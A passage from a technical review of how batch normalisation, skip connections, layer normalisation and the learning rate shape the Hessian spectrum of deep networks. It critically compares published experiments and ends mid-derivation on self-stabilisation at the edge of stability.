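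Multiplying the whole Hessian by a constant leaves the outlier ratio unchanged, but rescaling a single layer can change it. Suppose two normalised layers have one large eigenvalue each, 100 and 10, and their curvatures do not interact. Doubling the first layer's weights reduces its eigenvalue to 25 and the ratio from 10 to 2.5, without changing the network's outputs. A ResNet's final layer normally has no batch normalisation after it, and neither do the parameters γ and β, so even doubling all the normalised weights together would change some parts of the Hessian and not others.

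### Normalising with the whole dataset

In a more specific test, Ghorbani and colleagues kept the normalisation layers and changed only the source of the mean and variance. Ioffe and Szegedy had noted that these statistics must come from the current mini-batch, and that training becomes slow and unstable when they come from the complete dataset. Ghorbani and colleagues reasoned that if batch normalisation speeds up training by suppressing outliers, full-data statistics should leave the outliers in place.

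They trained ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 once with each kind of statistics. After 6,000 steps, the network with full-data statistics had strong outliers and the other did not, and this difference lasted for the rest of training. The network with outliers also trained much more slowly. The largest eigenvalue and the scale of the weights were roughly the same in both networks, so the outliers must have stood out because the remaining eigenvalues were closer to zero. Here, "outliers return" describes a fall in the rest of the spectrum, which measuring sharpness alone would not detect.

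The result matched a prediction, which counts in its favour, but the experiment has a serious weakness. Ghorbani and colleagues had to divide the learning rate by 100 to make the network train at all with full-data statistics. They also needed at least 400 initial steps with a learning rate of zero for the statistics to settle. Inception V3 trained this way only at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They do not say whether they also reduced the comparison network's learning rate. If they did not, slower training is to be expected, because 6,000 steps at a hundredth of the usual rate move the weights about as far as 60 ordinary steps. The comparison at 6,000 steps could then be between a network near the start of training and one well into it.

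Changing the statistics probably also changed how the gradient was calculated. The settling period suggests that the layers used stored running averages, which differentiation treats as constants. In the gradient calculation, such a layer is a fixed shift and rescaling, so at each step the network behaves much like one without batch normalisation. The outliers may have returned for that reason, rather than because the full-data averages are more accurate.

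### ResNets of four depths

Yao and colleagues trained ResNets with 20, 32, 38 and 56 layers on CIFAR-10. At each depth they trained a standard network, one without batch normalisation and one without skip connections. They trained each network for 180 epochs with momentum and cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 80 and 120. They tried five initial learning rates between 0.001 and 0.1 and analysed the best run for each network. At every checkpoint they measured the largest eigenvalue, the trace and the spectral density of the Hessian. They repeated the experiments on CIFAR-100 for the three shallower depths.

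Removing batch normalisation from ResNet-20 made the loss flatter. At the end of training, the largest eigenvalue was about 100 without it and 150 with it, and the trace was also lower without it. Removing it from ResNet-32 made the loss sharper. The trace rose to about 10,000, compared with 2,000 for the standard network, and the eigenvalues spanned a much wider range. ResNet-38 behaved like ResNet-32. Yao and colleagues concluded that the claim that batch normalisation smooths the loss holds only for deeper networks.

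The accuracies show how different the compared networks were:

| Depth | CIFAR-10, with | CIFAR-10, without | CIFAR-100, with | CIFAR-100, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 92.01% | 87.27% | 66.47% | 62.82% |
| 32 | 92.05% | 66.57% | 68.26% | 25.89% |
| 38 | 92.37% | 53.65% | 69.06% | 11.25% |
| 56 | 93.59% | did not train | not tested | not tested |

At 32 layers, one network has learned the task and the other has largely failed to. Whatever the architecture, the Hessian depends on how well the network fits its data. In G, each example has a weight of roughly p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to its true class. If the average weight rose from 0.04 to 0.2, the trace of G would rise fivefold, enough to explain the gap between 2,000 and 10,000, with no change in how the outputs depend on the network's parameters. R also grows with the errors, but it may add little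 to the trace, because its positive and negative eigenvalues nearly cancelled in Papyan's measurements.

A fairer comparison would stop training the standard ResNet-32 once its training loss equals the final loss of the network without batch normalisation, and measure the curvature of both at that loss. Yao and colleagues describe the deeper networks without batch normalisation as having reached sharp minima with high training loss. It is unclear from these runs whether high curvature kept the loss from falling or the high loss kept the curvature high.

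The ResNet-20 result is harder to dismiss on these grounds. The network without batch normalisation was less accurate, so the difference in fit should have raised its curvature, yet it was still flatter. The size of the weights could still explain the result, since the raw eigenvalues of the standard network depend on it and those figures do not correct for it. The learning rate could also explain it, because a high rate tends to hold the largest eigenvalue down, and Yao and colleagues chose the best rate for each network separately but do not list the choices.

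These results do not directly contradict the outlier measurements. For example, if ResNet-20 had invented tenth-largest eigenvalues of 2 without batch normalisation and 30 with it, the outlier ratios would be 50 and 5, even though sharpness is lower without batch normalisation. This explanation is consistent with the observation that, without batch normalisation, the spectrum of ResNet-20 contracted at first and stayed centred on zero for at least the first 30 epochs. The results therefore conflict mainly with the claim that batch normalisation lowers absolute curvature.

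### Removing it from one stage at a time

Yao and colleagues also removed batch normalisation from one part of the network at a time. A ResNet for CIFAR has three stages, groups of blocks that work at the same image resolution, and the later stages have more channels. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-100:

| Batch normalisation removed from | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-38 |
|---|---|---|---|
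| Nowhere | 66.47% | 68.26% | 69.06% |
| Stage 1 | 65.69% | 65.74% | 67.31% |
| Stage 2 | 65.62% | 64.68% | 66.46% |
| Stage 3 | 65.63% | 64.57% | 61.04% |

They report that the trace rose fastest when the third stage had no batch normalisation, and that this stage also mattered most for accuracy. The accuracy results clearly support the second claim only for ResNet-38, which lost 8 points without batch normalisation in the third stage and 2 or 3 points without it in either of the other stages. The losses were nearly equal for all three stages in ResNet-20, and for the second and third stages in ResNet-32. The third stage also contains about three quarters of a ResNet-32's weights, so it would probably contribute most to a change in the trace even if batch normalisation were equally useful everywhere.

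These partial removals make better experiments than the complete ones because most of the networks still trained to within four points of the original. The effects are also not additive. ResNet-32 lost about 10 points in total over the three separate removals, but 42 points without any batch normalisation. A normalised stage probably brings the activations back to a standard size, which repairs some of the damage from the stage without it.

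### Why outliers shrink without disappearing

In 2018 Papyan found outliers in two networks with batch normalisation, VGG11 and ResNet18. The VGG11 results are weaker evidence because batch normalisation only replaced the dropout layers, which in the usual VGG design sit between the fully connected layers at the end. He does not mention any batch normalisation in the convolutional layers, which make up most of the depth. The standard ResNet18 has batch normalisation after every convolution, and his ResNet18, trained on 136 MNIST digits per class, still had a group of clearly separate eigenvalues. Batch normalisation can therefore bring the outliers closer to the bulk without removing them.

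His 2020 paper explains this through the class means that produce the outliers. A class's mean gradient scales with its mean activations, which are the sum of a global mean common to all classes and a part specific to the class. Suppose the global mean has length 10 and the class-specific part has length 1, at right angles to it. The squared length of the class's mean activations is then 101, and the outlier grows in proportion to this squared length. Subtracting the global mean reduces the squared length to 1 but leaves the class-specific part, which Papyan stresses carries the information the network needs to tell classes apart.

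The explanation fits the ablations, but most ResNets apply a ReLU after the normalisation, which sets negative values to zero and so creates a new positive mean. If the normalised activations follow a standard Gaussian, their mean after the ReLU is about 0.4, and the squared mean (0.16) is almost a third of the mean square (0.5). The next layer therefore receives activations with a sizeable global mean, so batch normalisation can have reduced the common part but not eliminated it.

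*The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks* (Karakida, Akaho and Amari, 2019) points to the same difficulty in a theoretical analysis of very wide fully connected networks with random starting weights. It studies the Fisher information matrix, which for the squared loss is the same as G. Without normalisation, the average eigenvalue shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the layer width, while the largest grows in proportion to M. The eigenvectors of the largest eigenvalues are the average gradients of the outputs, E[∇fₖ], one for each output k.

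Subtracting from each output fₖ its mean over the data, E[fₖ], makes the average gradient zero, so it should remove the steep directions. Karakida and colleagues showed that it does, provided the number of examples grows with the width. In simulations of three-layer networks with as many examples as units per layer, the largest eigenvalue stopped growing with the width. This effect required subtracting the mean but not dividing by the standard deviation.

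The calculation also suggests why full-data statistics gave the result they did. The average gradient disappears only if the mean is differentiated as a function of the weights. If the mean is a stored constant, its derivative is zero, so ∇fₖ and the large eigenvalues of G are unchanged.

However, the theory's main result requires batch normalisation in the last layer, on the network's outputs, where standard ResNets do not have it. ResNets use it in the middle layers, and Karakida and colleagues found that, in many settings, normalising those layers does not lower the largest eigenvalue. This does not refute the measurements on trained ResNets, because their networks are untrained and have no convolutions or skip connections, but the theory as it stands cannot explain those measurements.

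### Early sharpness and usable learning rates

In *A Loss Curvature Perspective on Training Instability in Deep Learning*, Gilmer, Ghorbani and colleagues (2021) studied the smoothing claim in practice by examining which learning rates a network can use before training diverges. They measured sharpness before and during training for many networks, at a range of learning rates. Some runs used warmup, which gradually raises the learning rate from zero to its highest value at the start of training.

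For a WideResNet (a ResNet with more channels per layer) on CIFAR-10, the results agreed with the claim. Removing batch normalisation raised the initial sharpness, and the network diverged within three steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Also multiplying the initial weights by 1.5 raised the sharpness further, and training then failed at any learning rate above 0.01.

DenseNets, in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers in its block, instead started out sharper with batch normalisation than without it, and some of the normalised networks diverged at lower learning rates. When Gilmer and colleagues added warmup, the normalised networks could train at rates above 0.1, while those without batch normalisation diverged at those rates with or without warmup.

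The scaling rule may explain this, though nobody seems to have tested it on these networks. The initial sharpness of a normalised DenseNet depends on the norm of its starting weights, which is arbitrary, and doubling those weights would cut the curvature in their layers by a factor of four. Steps that are too large increase the norm, which lowers the curvature until the steps are stable again. A network without batch normalisation lacks this mechanism. Tracking the norm during warmup would show whether the weights grow in this way.

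The position of the normalisation layers also mattered. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Gilmer and colleagues compared the usual block with two variants that put normalisation and the ReLU before the convolution, one in each order. All three had batch normalisation, but the variants started out sharper and diverged at learning rates above 0.5, while the usual block could train at rates as high as 10. Experiments that only add or remove batch normalisation therefore miss the effect of its position, which can change the highest usable learning rate 20-fold.

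Networks without batch normalisation can also reach high learning rates. With 1,000 steps of warmup, a WideResNet without it reached 97.2 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 without it reached 76.2 per cent on ImageNet. These results matched those of initialisation methods designed for networks without normalisation. On CIFAR-10, networks without batch normalisation needed extra regularisation (measures against overfitting) to do as well on test images as networks with it.

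Batch normalisation helped most with large mini-batches. Gilmer and colleagues counted the steps a WideResNet needed to reach 85 per cent validation accuracy with batches of 16 to 4,096 images. With batch normalisation, the number of steps fell almost in proportion to the increase in batch size, and the best learning rate rose with batch size. Without batch normalisation, and with larger initial weights, bigger batches hardly reduced the number of steps, because the best learning rate stayed near 0.003, close to the highest at which training did not diverge.

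These experiments also suggest how the conflicting sharpness results might be reconciled. Gilmer and colleagues found that sharpness in the middle of training depends mostly on the learning rate, and they cite earlier work in which batch normalisation smoothed the loss only when combined with a high rate. Batch normalisation may therefore lower the measured sharpness indirectly, by making a high rate usable. Comparing networks at the same learning rate could then give a different result from comparing each at its best rate, as Yao and colleagues did, and both results could be correct.

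### Layer normalisation in transformers

Transformers generally use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. It rescales each token's activations by their own mean and variance, without using other examples. In the theory of Karakida and colleagues, this does not remove the largest eigenvalues. This is probably because the corresponding directions come from an average over examples, which an operation on one example at a time cannot subtract.

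Gilmer and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with layer normalisation before each sublayer, after it, or not at all. Without normalisation, the gradient at the starting weights had a length of about 10²⁰, and warmup alone could not make training succeed. Training succeeded when they also divided the initial weights by four and capped the size of the gradient. The network then had a BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) of 27.10 on English–German translation, against 27.01 with layer normalisation. Both normalised versions could diverge even from starting points with low sharpness, because their curvature rose rapidly in the first steps, which measuring only the initial Hessian would not show.

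More recent work has approached layer normalisation mainly through bounds and gradients. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) derives limits on its first and second derivatives as part of a calculation of the full transformer Hessian. For a matrix X of activations, with one row for each token and n columns, the bound on the first derivative is

‖J‖ ≤ 1/σ_min + ‖X‖²/(√n σ_min³)

where σ_min is the length of the shortest row after subtracting each row's mean. Doubling X halves the bound, in line with the scaling rule for gradients. The bound becomes very large if even one token has nearly equal activations, since the layer then divides by a number close to zero. Layer normalisation can therefore amplify changes as well as damp them. As with the theorems on batch normalisation, this limits one component of the network and does not give the eigenvalues of the whole.

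*Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) reports how unevenly the gradient is spread over the parts of a transformer. It uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all parts have equally large gradients and close to 1 if one part has nearly all of the total. Layer normalisation made the gradients more uneven when placed after each sublayer, but made little difference when placed before. On RTE, a small dataset of sentence pairs, the coefficient was 0.867 without layer normalisation, 0.880 with it before each sublayer and 0.941 with it after. On CB, a similar dataset, it was 0.850 without layer normalisation and 0.873 with it before each sublayer, a difference within the margin of error. Uneven gradients do not by themselves imply outliers in the Hessian spectrum. Testing for outliers would require spectra from transformers trained to the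 same loss with each arrangement, including one without layer normalisation, which can be trained with smaller initial weights.

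## Experiments that remove skip connections

Networks of moderate depth still train without skip connections, so removing them does less damage than removing batch normalisation. The effect on the Hessian should therefore be easier to measure. However, two groups compared full spectra of ResNet-32 with and without skip connections on CIFAR-10 and got opposite results. Both were testing the claim, based on plots by Li and colleagues, that skip connections smooth the loss.

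### How the loss plots work

Each plot starts from trained weights θ* and two random directions d and e in weight space, and shows the loss L(θ* + αd + βe) as α and β vary. Directions drawn without any rescaling would give misleading plots, because a step of length 1 barely affects a network with large weights and can ruin one with small weights. Li and colleagues therefore rescale the directions filter by filter, where a filter is the set of weights that produces one output channel. If d_f is the part of d that belongs to filter f, and θ_f holds the filter's trained weights, they replace

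d_f ← ‖θ_f‖ d_f / ‖d_f‖

so that every filter moves in proportion to its own size. They leave the batch normalisation parameters unchanged.

They showed why filter normalisation is needed by training a nine-layer VGG network with batches of 128 or 8,192 images. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked flatter than the large-batch one. With weight decay the order reversed, although small batches gave the lower test error both times. The reversal came from the size of the weights, which doesn't affect the network's outputs when batch normalisation is used. With filter normalisation, the large-batch solutions looked somewhat sharper.

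They then plotted the loss surfaces of ResNets with 20, 56 and 110 layers, with and without skip connections. At 20 layers, removing the connections made little visible difference. At 56 layers, the network without them had large regions where the gradient did not point towards the solution at the centre, and at 110 layers the surface was rougher still. With skip connections, the innermost contour had almost the same shape at 20 and 110 layers. Adding more filters per layer also removed the chaotic regions from 56-layer networks without skip connections.

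Li and colleagues suggest that the shape of the loss surface matters mostly at the start of training. Random initial weights usually give a loss below 2.5. Where the plotted surface is smooth, the bowl around the solution rises to a loss of 4 or more, so training probably starts inside it. In deep networks without skip connections, the bowl is shallower, and training may start outside it, where gradients are uninformative. SGD could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections, even at very low learning rates.

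### What a two-dimensional slice can miss

A random slice averages over all the eigenvalues. In a network with 460,000 weights, ten outliers of 100 add only about 0.002 to the average curvature along a random direction of length 1. Filter normalisation changes the average to

E[dᵀHd] = Σ_f (‖θ_f‖² / n_f) trace(H_f)

where n_f is the number of weights in filter f and H_f is the filter's own block of the Hessian. Doubling the weights of a batch-normalised filter multiplies ‖θ_f‖² by four and divides the trace by four, so the plot does not change. The plots therefore correct for weight scale, which raw eigenvalues do not, but they still hide outliers.

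Li and colleagues warned that a surface that looks convex only shows that positive curvature dominates on average. To look for hidden negative curvature, they computed the smallest and largest Hessian eigenvalues at each point of the plots and mapped the ratio |λ_min/λ_max|. The ratio was small where the surface looked convex and large in the chaotic regions. This supports what the plots show about convexity, but not what they show about sharpness, because shrinking every eigenvalue tenfold would leave the ratio unchanged.

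The plots also cover a much larger region than the Hessian describes. At α = 1, every filter has moved a distance equal to its own norm. A surface can be flat at the centre and chaotic further out, so smaller eigenvalues at the trained weights would not by themselves contradict the plots.

The networks also differed in how well they fitted the data. At 110 layers, the final training loss was 0.002 with skip connections and 0.258 without them. The deeper networks without skip connections needed a lower initial learning rate, 0.01 instead of 0.1.

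### Opposite results for ResNet-32

Ghorbani and colleagues compared ResNet-32 with and without skip connections at step 40,000. Without skip connections, all the Hessian eigenvalues were substantially closer to zero. They presented this as contradicting Li and colleagues' plots, although those plots showed little effect from removing skip connections at 20 layers and did not include a 32-layer network.

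Yao and colleagues found the opposite. In their ResNets, the Hessian trace was higher without skip connections at every depth, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The largest eigenvalue and the range of the spectrum also rose, and both grew with depth. They call these increases slight, and removing batch normalisation caused much larger ones in the deeper networks. When they plotted the loss along the top two Hessian eigenvectors, which a random slice would almost certainly miss, the solutions without skip connections again looked sharper.

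The two studies disagree, because the top eigenvalue and the range cannot grow if all the eigenvalues shrink in magnitude. A higher trace alone would not be a contradiction. For example, if eigenvalues of 10 and −8 shrink to 5 and −1, the trace rises from 2 to 4.

Yao and colleagues also removed the skip connections from one stage at a time. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Skip connections removed from | ResNet-20 | ResNet-32 | ResNet-38 | ResNet-56 |
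|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 92.01% | 92.05% | 92.37% | 93.59% |
| Everywhere | 90.66% | 89.8% | 88.92% | 87.38% |
| Stage 1 | 91.52% | 92.27% | 91.74% | 91.79% |
| Stage 2 | 91.06% | 91.07% | 91.08% | 91.28% |
| Stage 3 | 91.54% | 92.09% | 92.14% | 92.34% |

Without any skip connections, accuracy falls as layers are added, which is the problem He and colleagues designed them to solve. Removing them from the second stage reduced accuracy the most at every depth, whereas removing batch normalisation from ResNet-38 mattered most in the third stage. The differences are small, and ResNet-32 did slightly better without skip connections in its first or third stage than with all of them, probably by chance. Removing skip connections from a single stage raised the Hessian trace only a little.

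### Possible reasons for the disagreement

The two studies' different results are not well explained by the most obvious difference between them, which is when they measured. Ghorbani and colleagues report one checkpoint, at step 40,000, or about 102 passes over CIFAR-10. Yao and colleagues followed the whole of training and found a higher trace without skip connections throughout their 180 passes. They first cut the learning rate after 80 passes, so their result holds both before and after a cut.

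Step 40,000 is also when Ghorbani and colleagues first cut the learning rate, and in their runs the large eigenvalues shrank substantially after that cut. They do not say whether they measured the two networks before or after it. Presumably they measured both before or both after, but if they measured the network with skip connections just before the cut and the other just after it, the cut alone could explain the contraction.

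The loss each network had reached could matter more, but the published data allow only a partial check. Each example's weight in G, p(1 − p), is larger when the prediction is less confident. For 56-layer networks, Li and colleagues report final training losses of 0.004 with skip connections and 0.024 without them, in each network's best run. If the errors were spread evenly over the examples, p(1 − p) would be about six times larger without skip connections. At 20 layers, where the losses were 0.017 and 0.025, it would be only about 1.5 times larger. A poorer fit could therefore produce both the higher curvature that Yao and colleagues measured without skip connections and its growth with depth.

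Label smoothing would remove much of this effect, because it limits how far p(1 − p) can fall. Ghorbani and colleagues used it, while Yao and colleagues do not mention it in their training details. This difference could explain why the extra curvature appeared in only one study, but not why the eigenvalues shrank in the other. Ghorbani and colleagues give no loss or accuracy for their network without skip connections. Yao and colleagues give test accuracies but list no training losses, though their surface plots show roughly what loss each network reached. Readers can therefore check the losses for only that study.

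The learning rates may also have differed, since Yao and colleagues tuned them separately for each network. If the networks without skip connections needed lower rates, as the deeper ones did for Li and colleagues, their largest eigenvalues could have grown further for that reason alone. Ghorbani and colleagues do not say whether they changed the learning-rate schedule for ResNet-32 when they removed its skip connections. Neither paper includes enough detail to test this explanation.

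Weight scale could also explain the result, but the published data cannot test this because neither study reports the norms of the weights. Both versions of the network have batch normalisation, so convolutional weights 1.4 times larger in the version without skip connections would halve the curvature in those layers. This is consistent with the whole spectrum contracting at once. Ghorbani and colleagues mention rescaling the spectra in their batch normalisation comparison, but not these. The VGG experiment by Li and colleagues shows that weight scale can reverse which of two solutions looks flatter.

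Neither group reports how much its result varies between random starting points. A repeat is feasible because ResNet-32 is small by current standards and both groups released their code. It would involve training both versions at the same learning rates from several starting points, recording the training loss and weight norms, and comparing spectra at equal loss, with and without label smoothing.

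### A flat loss that is hard to train

Even if the contraction is real, the network without skip connections is not necessarily easier to train. In a chain of ten layers with one weight each, an input of 1 gives the output f = w₁w₂⋯w₁₀. If every weight is 0.1, the derivative of f with respect to one weight is the product of the other nine, 10⁻⁹, and its square is 10⁻¹⁸. Adding a skip connection around each layer changes the output to f = (1 + w₁)(1 + w₂)⋯(1 + w₁₀). With the same weights, each factor is 1.1, so the derivative is 1.1⁹ ≈ 2.36 and its square is about 5.6.

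With the squared loss ½(f − 2)², these squares are the diagonal entries of G. The only nonzero eigenvalue of G is the sum of these entries over the ten layers, which is 10⁻¹⁷ for the plain chain and about 56 for the chain with skip connections. The remainder term R adds curvature of less than 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the plain chain, so the plain chain's loss is almost flat.

At the start of training, the plain chain's weights have almost no effect on its output, so the loss has little curvature and a tiny gradient. At a learning rate of 0.01, the chain with skip connections gets within one per cent of the target in seven steps, while the plain chain needs more than 600 million. Raising the rate helps only up to roughly 0.057, above which gradient descent diverges at the solution, where the largest curvature is about 35. Even at that rate, the plain chain needs over 100 million steps.

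The two chains have the same loss surface, shifted by 1 along every axis, so they have the same curvature at the solution and differ only in where training starts on that surface. *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities* (2017) analyses linear networks that reduce to chains like these. The plain network has a saddle point at the origin, close to where small random weights start, and skip connections move this saddle point to −1 on each axis. In simulations with ten layers, the networks with skip connections learned clearly faster.

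The chain shows only that small eigenvalues can come from a network whose output barely changes when its weights change. It does not explain why Ghorbani and colleagues found smaller eigenvalues, because ResNet-32's batch normalisation layers keep rescaling the signal, which makes it a much less extreme case.

### Later evidence

Nobody appears to have repeated the full-spectrum comparison. The closest recent measurement is in Bolshim and Kugaevskikh's *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (2026). They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without skip connections, from five random starts each, and took second derivatives of the loss with respect to the activations at five points in the network, not the weights. Rescaling the weights before a normalisation layer does not change these derivatives, so weight scale cannot explain their results. Separately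 tuned learning rates cannot explain them either, because both versions used the same schedule, starting at a learning rate of 0.1.

Curvature was higher with skip connections at the start of training, but mostly lower with them by epoch 50. At the starting weights, the curvature linking the first and last measurement points was about 0.048 with skip connections and 0.000033 without them. By epoch 50, the curvature at single measurement points averaged 1.05 with them and 3.81 without, and between neighbouring points it was 0.87 with them and 2.16 without. The two were nearly equal only for the most distant pair. Which network appears to have higher curvature can therefore depend on the checkpoint, although the reversal came well before the 102 passes at which Ghorbani and colleagues measured.

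The initial gap may be partly an artefact, because Bolshim and Kugaevskikh used stored batch statistics. These normally start at a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the normalisation layers may have done almost nothing initially. The result at epoch 50 agrees with Yao and colleagues, but test accuracy was 80.8 per cent with skip connections and 77.0 per cent without, so a difference in fit could again explain the result. The measurements also used only 32 images, and activation curvature does not determine the spectrum of the weight Hessian.

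Recent theory suggests the opposite, at least for the network's derivatives. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) studies what it calls the structure matrix, whose eigenvalues depend on the size of the network's first derivatives. Without skip connections, these derivatives can shrink exponentially with depth. The paper argues that when skip connections are present, adding layers increases the matrix's smallest and largest eigenvalues and makes the network easier to train. As in the chain, larger eigenvalues go with faster learning.

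The argument holds only if each block stretches its input in every direction, so that all singular values of the block's derivative, including the skip connection, exceed 1. The paper calls this a mild condition that standard ReLU blocks satisfy. That seems doubtful. If the layers in a block have a derivative of −0.1 in some direction, the skip connection adds 1 and the block multiplies the signal there by 0.9. Small random weights produce about as many shrinking directions as stretching ones.

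## How the learning rate limits the largest eigenvalue

The learning rate limits how large the top Hessian eigenvalue can grow. This limit follows from a short calculation on a quadratic loss, and researchers have found that real networks often train very close to it. Many comparisons of networks with and without batch normalisation or skip connections are therefore hard to interpret, because the networks may have trained at different learning rates.

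### The stability threshold

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, one step of gradient descent on a quadratic loss multiplies the distance x from the minimum by a fixed factor:

x ← (1 − ηλ)x

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if the factor 1 − ηλ lies between −1 and 1, so λ must be positive and less than 2/η. This upper limit, called the stability threshold, is 20 when η = 0.1. If λ = 19, the factor is −0.9. Each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it, and after 50 steps about 0.5% of the initial distance remains. If λ = 21, the factor is −1.1 and the distance grows. A single eigenvalue above 2/η is therefore enough to make gradient descent diverge.

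With momentum parameter b, the rule becomes

xₜ₊₁ = (1 + b − ηλ)xₜ − bxₜ₋₁

At the threshold, x changes sign at every step without growing or shrinking, so xₜ₊₁ and xₜ₋₁ both equal −xₜ. Substituting this gives ηλ = 2 + 2b, so the threshold is 2(1 + b)/η, or 38 for η = 0.1 and b = 0.9. Momentum raises the threshold because successive gradients along an oscillating direction have opposite signs and partly cancel.

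### Sharpness peaks early under SGD

Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2018), in *On the Relation Between the Sharpest Directions of DNN Loss*, measured the top eigenvalues during SGD training of several networks, including a four-layer convolutional network and a ResNet-32 without batch normalisation. The eigenvalues grew in the first epochs, peaked, and then fell or levelled off. Higher learning rates gave lower and earlier peaks, as we would expect from the threshold. Smaller mini-batches had the same effect. More momentum also lowered the peak, although we would expect a higher one from the formula 2(1 + b)/η.

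They then altered the updates of a convolutional network that had already trained for four epochs. Removing the component along the top eigenvector from every update led to about the same loss but higher sharpness. Keeping only that component lowered sharpness but raised the loss. Movement along the top eigenvector therefore helps to keep sharpness down, which a correlation between learning rate and sharpness could not have shown.

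Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that sharpness rises until SGD becomes unstable along the top eigenvector. They called this moment the break-even point. In their model, SGD is stable as long as

(1 − ηλ)² + η²s²(N − B)/(B(N − 1)) ≤ 1

where λ is the sharpness, N the number of training examples, B the mini-batch size and s² the variance, from one example to the next, of the curvature along the top eigenvector. With the full dataset, B = N and the limit is 2/η. With η = 0.1, s = 100 and 50,000 examples, the limit is about 19.0 for batches of 512 and 14.7 for batches of 128. The model assumes that every example's loss has its minimum at the same point along the top eigenvector, which is clearly untrue of real data.

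In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the largest Hessian eigenvalue peaked at 26.27 with a learning rate of 0.1 and at 211.17 with a rate of 0.01. Both peaks are above 2/η, where η is the learning rate, which gives 20 and 200 respectively. The excess may come from measuring the Hessian on only about 5 per cent of the training images, since small samples raise the largest eigenvalue. The highest values appeared early in training, when the network classified about 60 per cent of the training images correctly.

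The same study challenges the view that batch normalisation by itself improves conditioning, which is poor when a few eigenvalues are far larger than the rest. The researchers mostly examined the covariance matrix of the gradients, whose top eigenvalues tend to resemble those of the Hessian. Its largest eigenvalue reached 12.05 in a network with batch normalisation at a learning rate of 0.001, and 3.30 in the same network without it at 0.01. The researchers concluded that batch normalisation improves conditioning only at a high learning rate. However, the ratio of the smallest nonzero eigenvalue to the largest reached 0.343 with batch normalisation and 0.24 without it, so the normalised network was better conditioned by this measure. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of batch normalisation, because the learning rates differed. The researchers left the conditioning of the Hessian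 itself to future work.

### Full-batch training at the threshold

Cohen and colleagues, in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, removed mini-batch noise by computing every gradient on all the training data. Their main example was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 200 tanh units, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. At a learning rate of 0.01, sharpness climbed to the threshold of 200. The weights then oscillated along the top eigenvector with growing amplitude, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge, and sharpness stayed at or just above 200. The loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased over longer periods.

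Cohen et al. (2021) called the steady rise in sharpness, the largest Hessian eigenvalue, "progressive sharpening" and the regime that follows it the "edge of stability". They found the same pattern in eleven small networks with different layers and activations, in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text and in a deep linear network. With momentum, sharpness rose to the higher stability threshold that momentum allows.

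To see how far sharpness would rise without this limit, they trained three standard networks on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to stay stable throughout:

| Network | Initial sharpness | Highest sharpness | Training accuracy at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG with batch normalisation | 6.38 | 2,227.6 | 99% |
| VGG without batch normalisation | 0.64 | 2,461.8 | 37.1% |
| ResNet-32 with batch normalisation | 1.07 | 760.6 | 43.2% |

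They stopped the last two runs early because such small steps took too much computation. To stay below the threshold throughout training, the normalised VGG would need a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas it finished in 329 steps at a rate of 0.16. These networks therefore reach the threshold at any practical learning rate.

Cohen and colleagues also examined whether batch normalisation smooths the loss. In full-batch training, sharpness settled near 2/η with and without it, so at a given learning rate it did not lower sharpness. They then re-examined the evidence of Santurkar and colleagues. In the VGG experiment, run at a learning rate of 0.1, the measured change in the gradient hovered around 20, which is 2/η, both with and without batch normalisation. A second experiment, on deep linear networks, had shown a large benefit from batch normalisation, but the loss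 was measured over steps 30 times as long as those used in training. At the actual step length, the difference disappeared. Batch normalisation still sped up training at every learning rate they compared, so lower sharpness cannot be the reason in those runs.

### When measured sharpness leaves the threshold

With the cross-entropy loss, sharpness often falls late in training because the softmax factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Cohen and colleagues confirmed this by leaving the factor out of G and finding that the top eigenvalue then kept rising until the end of training. Sharpness can therefore be low at the end of training even if the threshold limited it earlier.

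In networks with batch normalisation, sharpness needs to be measured between training steps as well. At very small learning rates, the sharpness measured at each step levelled off below 2/η, although the loss behaved as it does at the edge of stability. When the researchers measured sharpness at eight evenly spaced points between each pair of successive steps, the highest value rose to 2/η and stayed there. They could not explain why only normalised networks needed these extra measurements. Most studies measure the Hessian only at saved weights, so they can underestimate the curvature along a normalised network's path during a step.

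### How training avoids divergence

Gradient descent on a quadratic diverges when the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Cohen and colleagues confirmed that training quickly diverged when they replaced the real loss with its quadratic approximation at the edge of stability. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2023), in *Self-Stabilization*, attributed the stability of training on the real loss to a third-order term, which the quadratic approximation omits.

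A loss with two weights is enough to show the effect:

L = ½(20 + y)x² − ½y

The curvature along x is 20 + y. The term −½y stands for the rest of the training loss, which falls as y grows. At η = 0.1, where the threshold is 20, a gradient step gives

x ← −(1 + 0.1y)x

y ← y + 0.05(1 − x²)

Training from x = 0.01 and y = 0 goes through four stages:

1. While x is tiny, y rises by about 0.05 per step, which takes the curvature along x above 20.
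2. Above 20, x changes sign and grows at every step. Its size reaches 1 at about step 45, with the curvature near 22.
3. Once x is larger than 1 in size, y starts to fall. At step 54, x is about 4 in size and the curvature drops below 20.
4. Below 20, x shrinks. The curvature reaches a low of about 17 near step 61 and then starts rising again.

The third stage works because the loss contains the product of the curvature and x². When x is large, reducing the curvature lowers the loss, so gradient descent reduces it. In a real network, x is the displacement along the top eigenvector and y is the amount by which sharpness S exceeds 2/η. The oscillation adds ½x²∇S to the gradient, which pushes the weights towards lower sharpness. The general rule for y is

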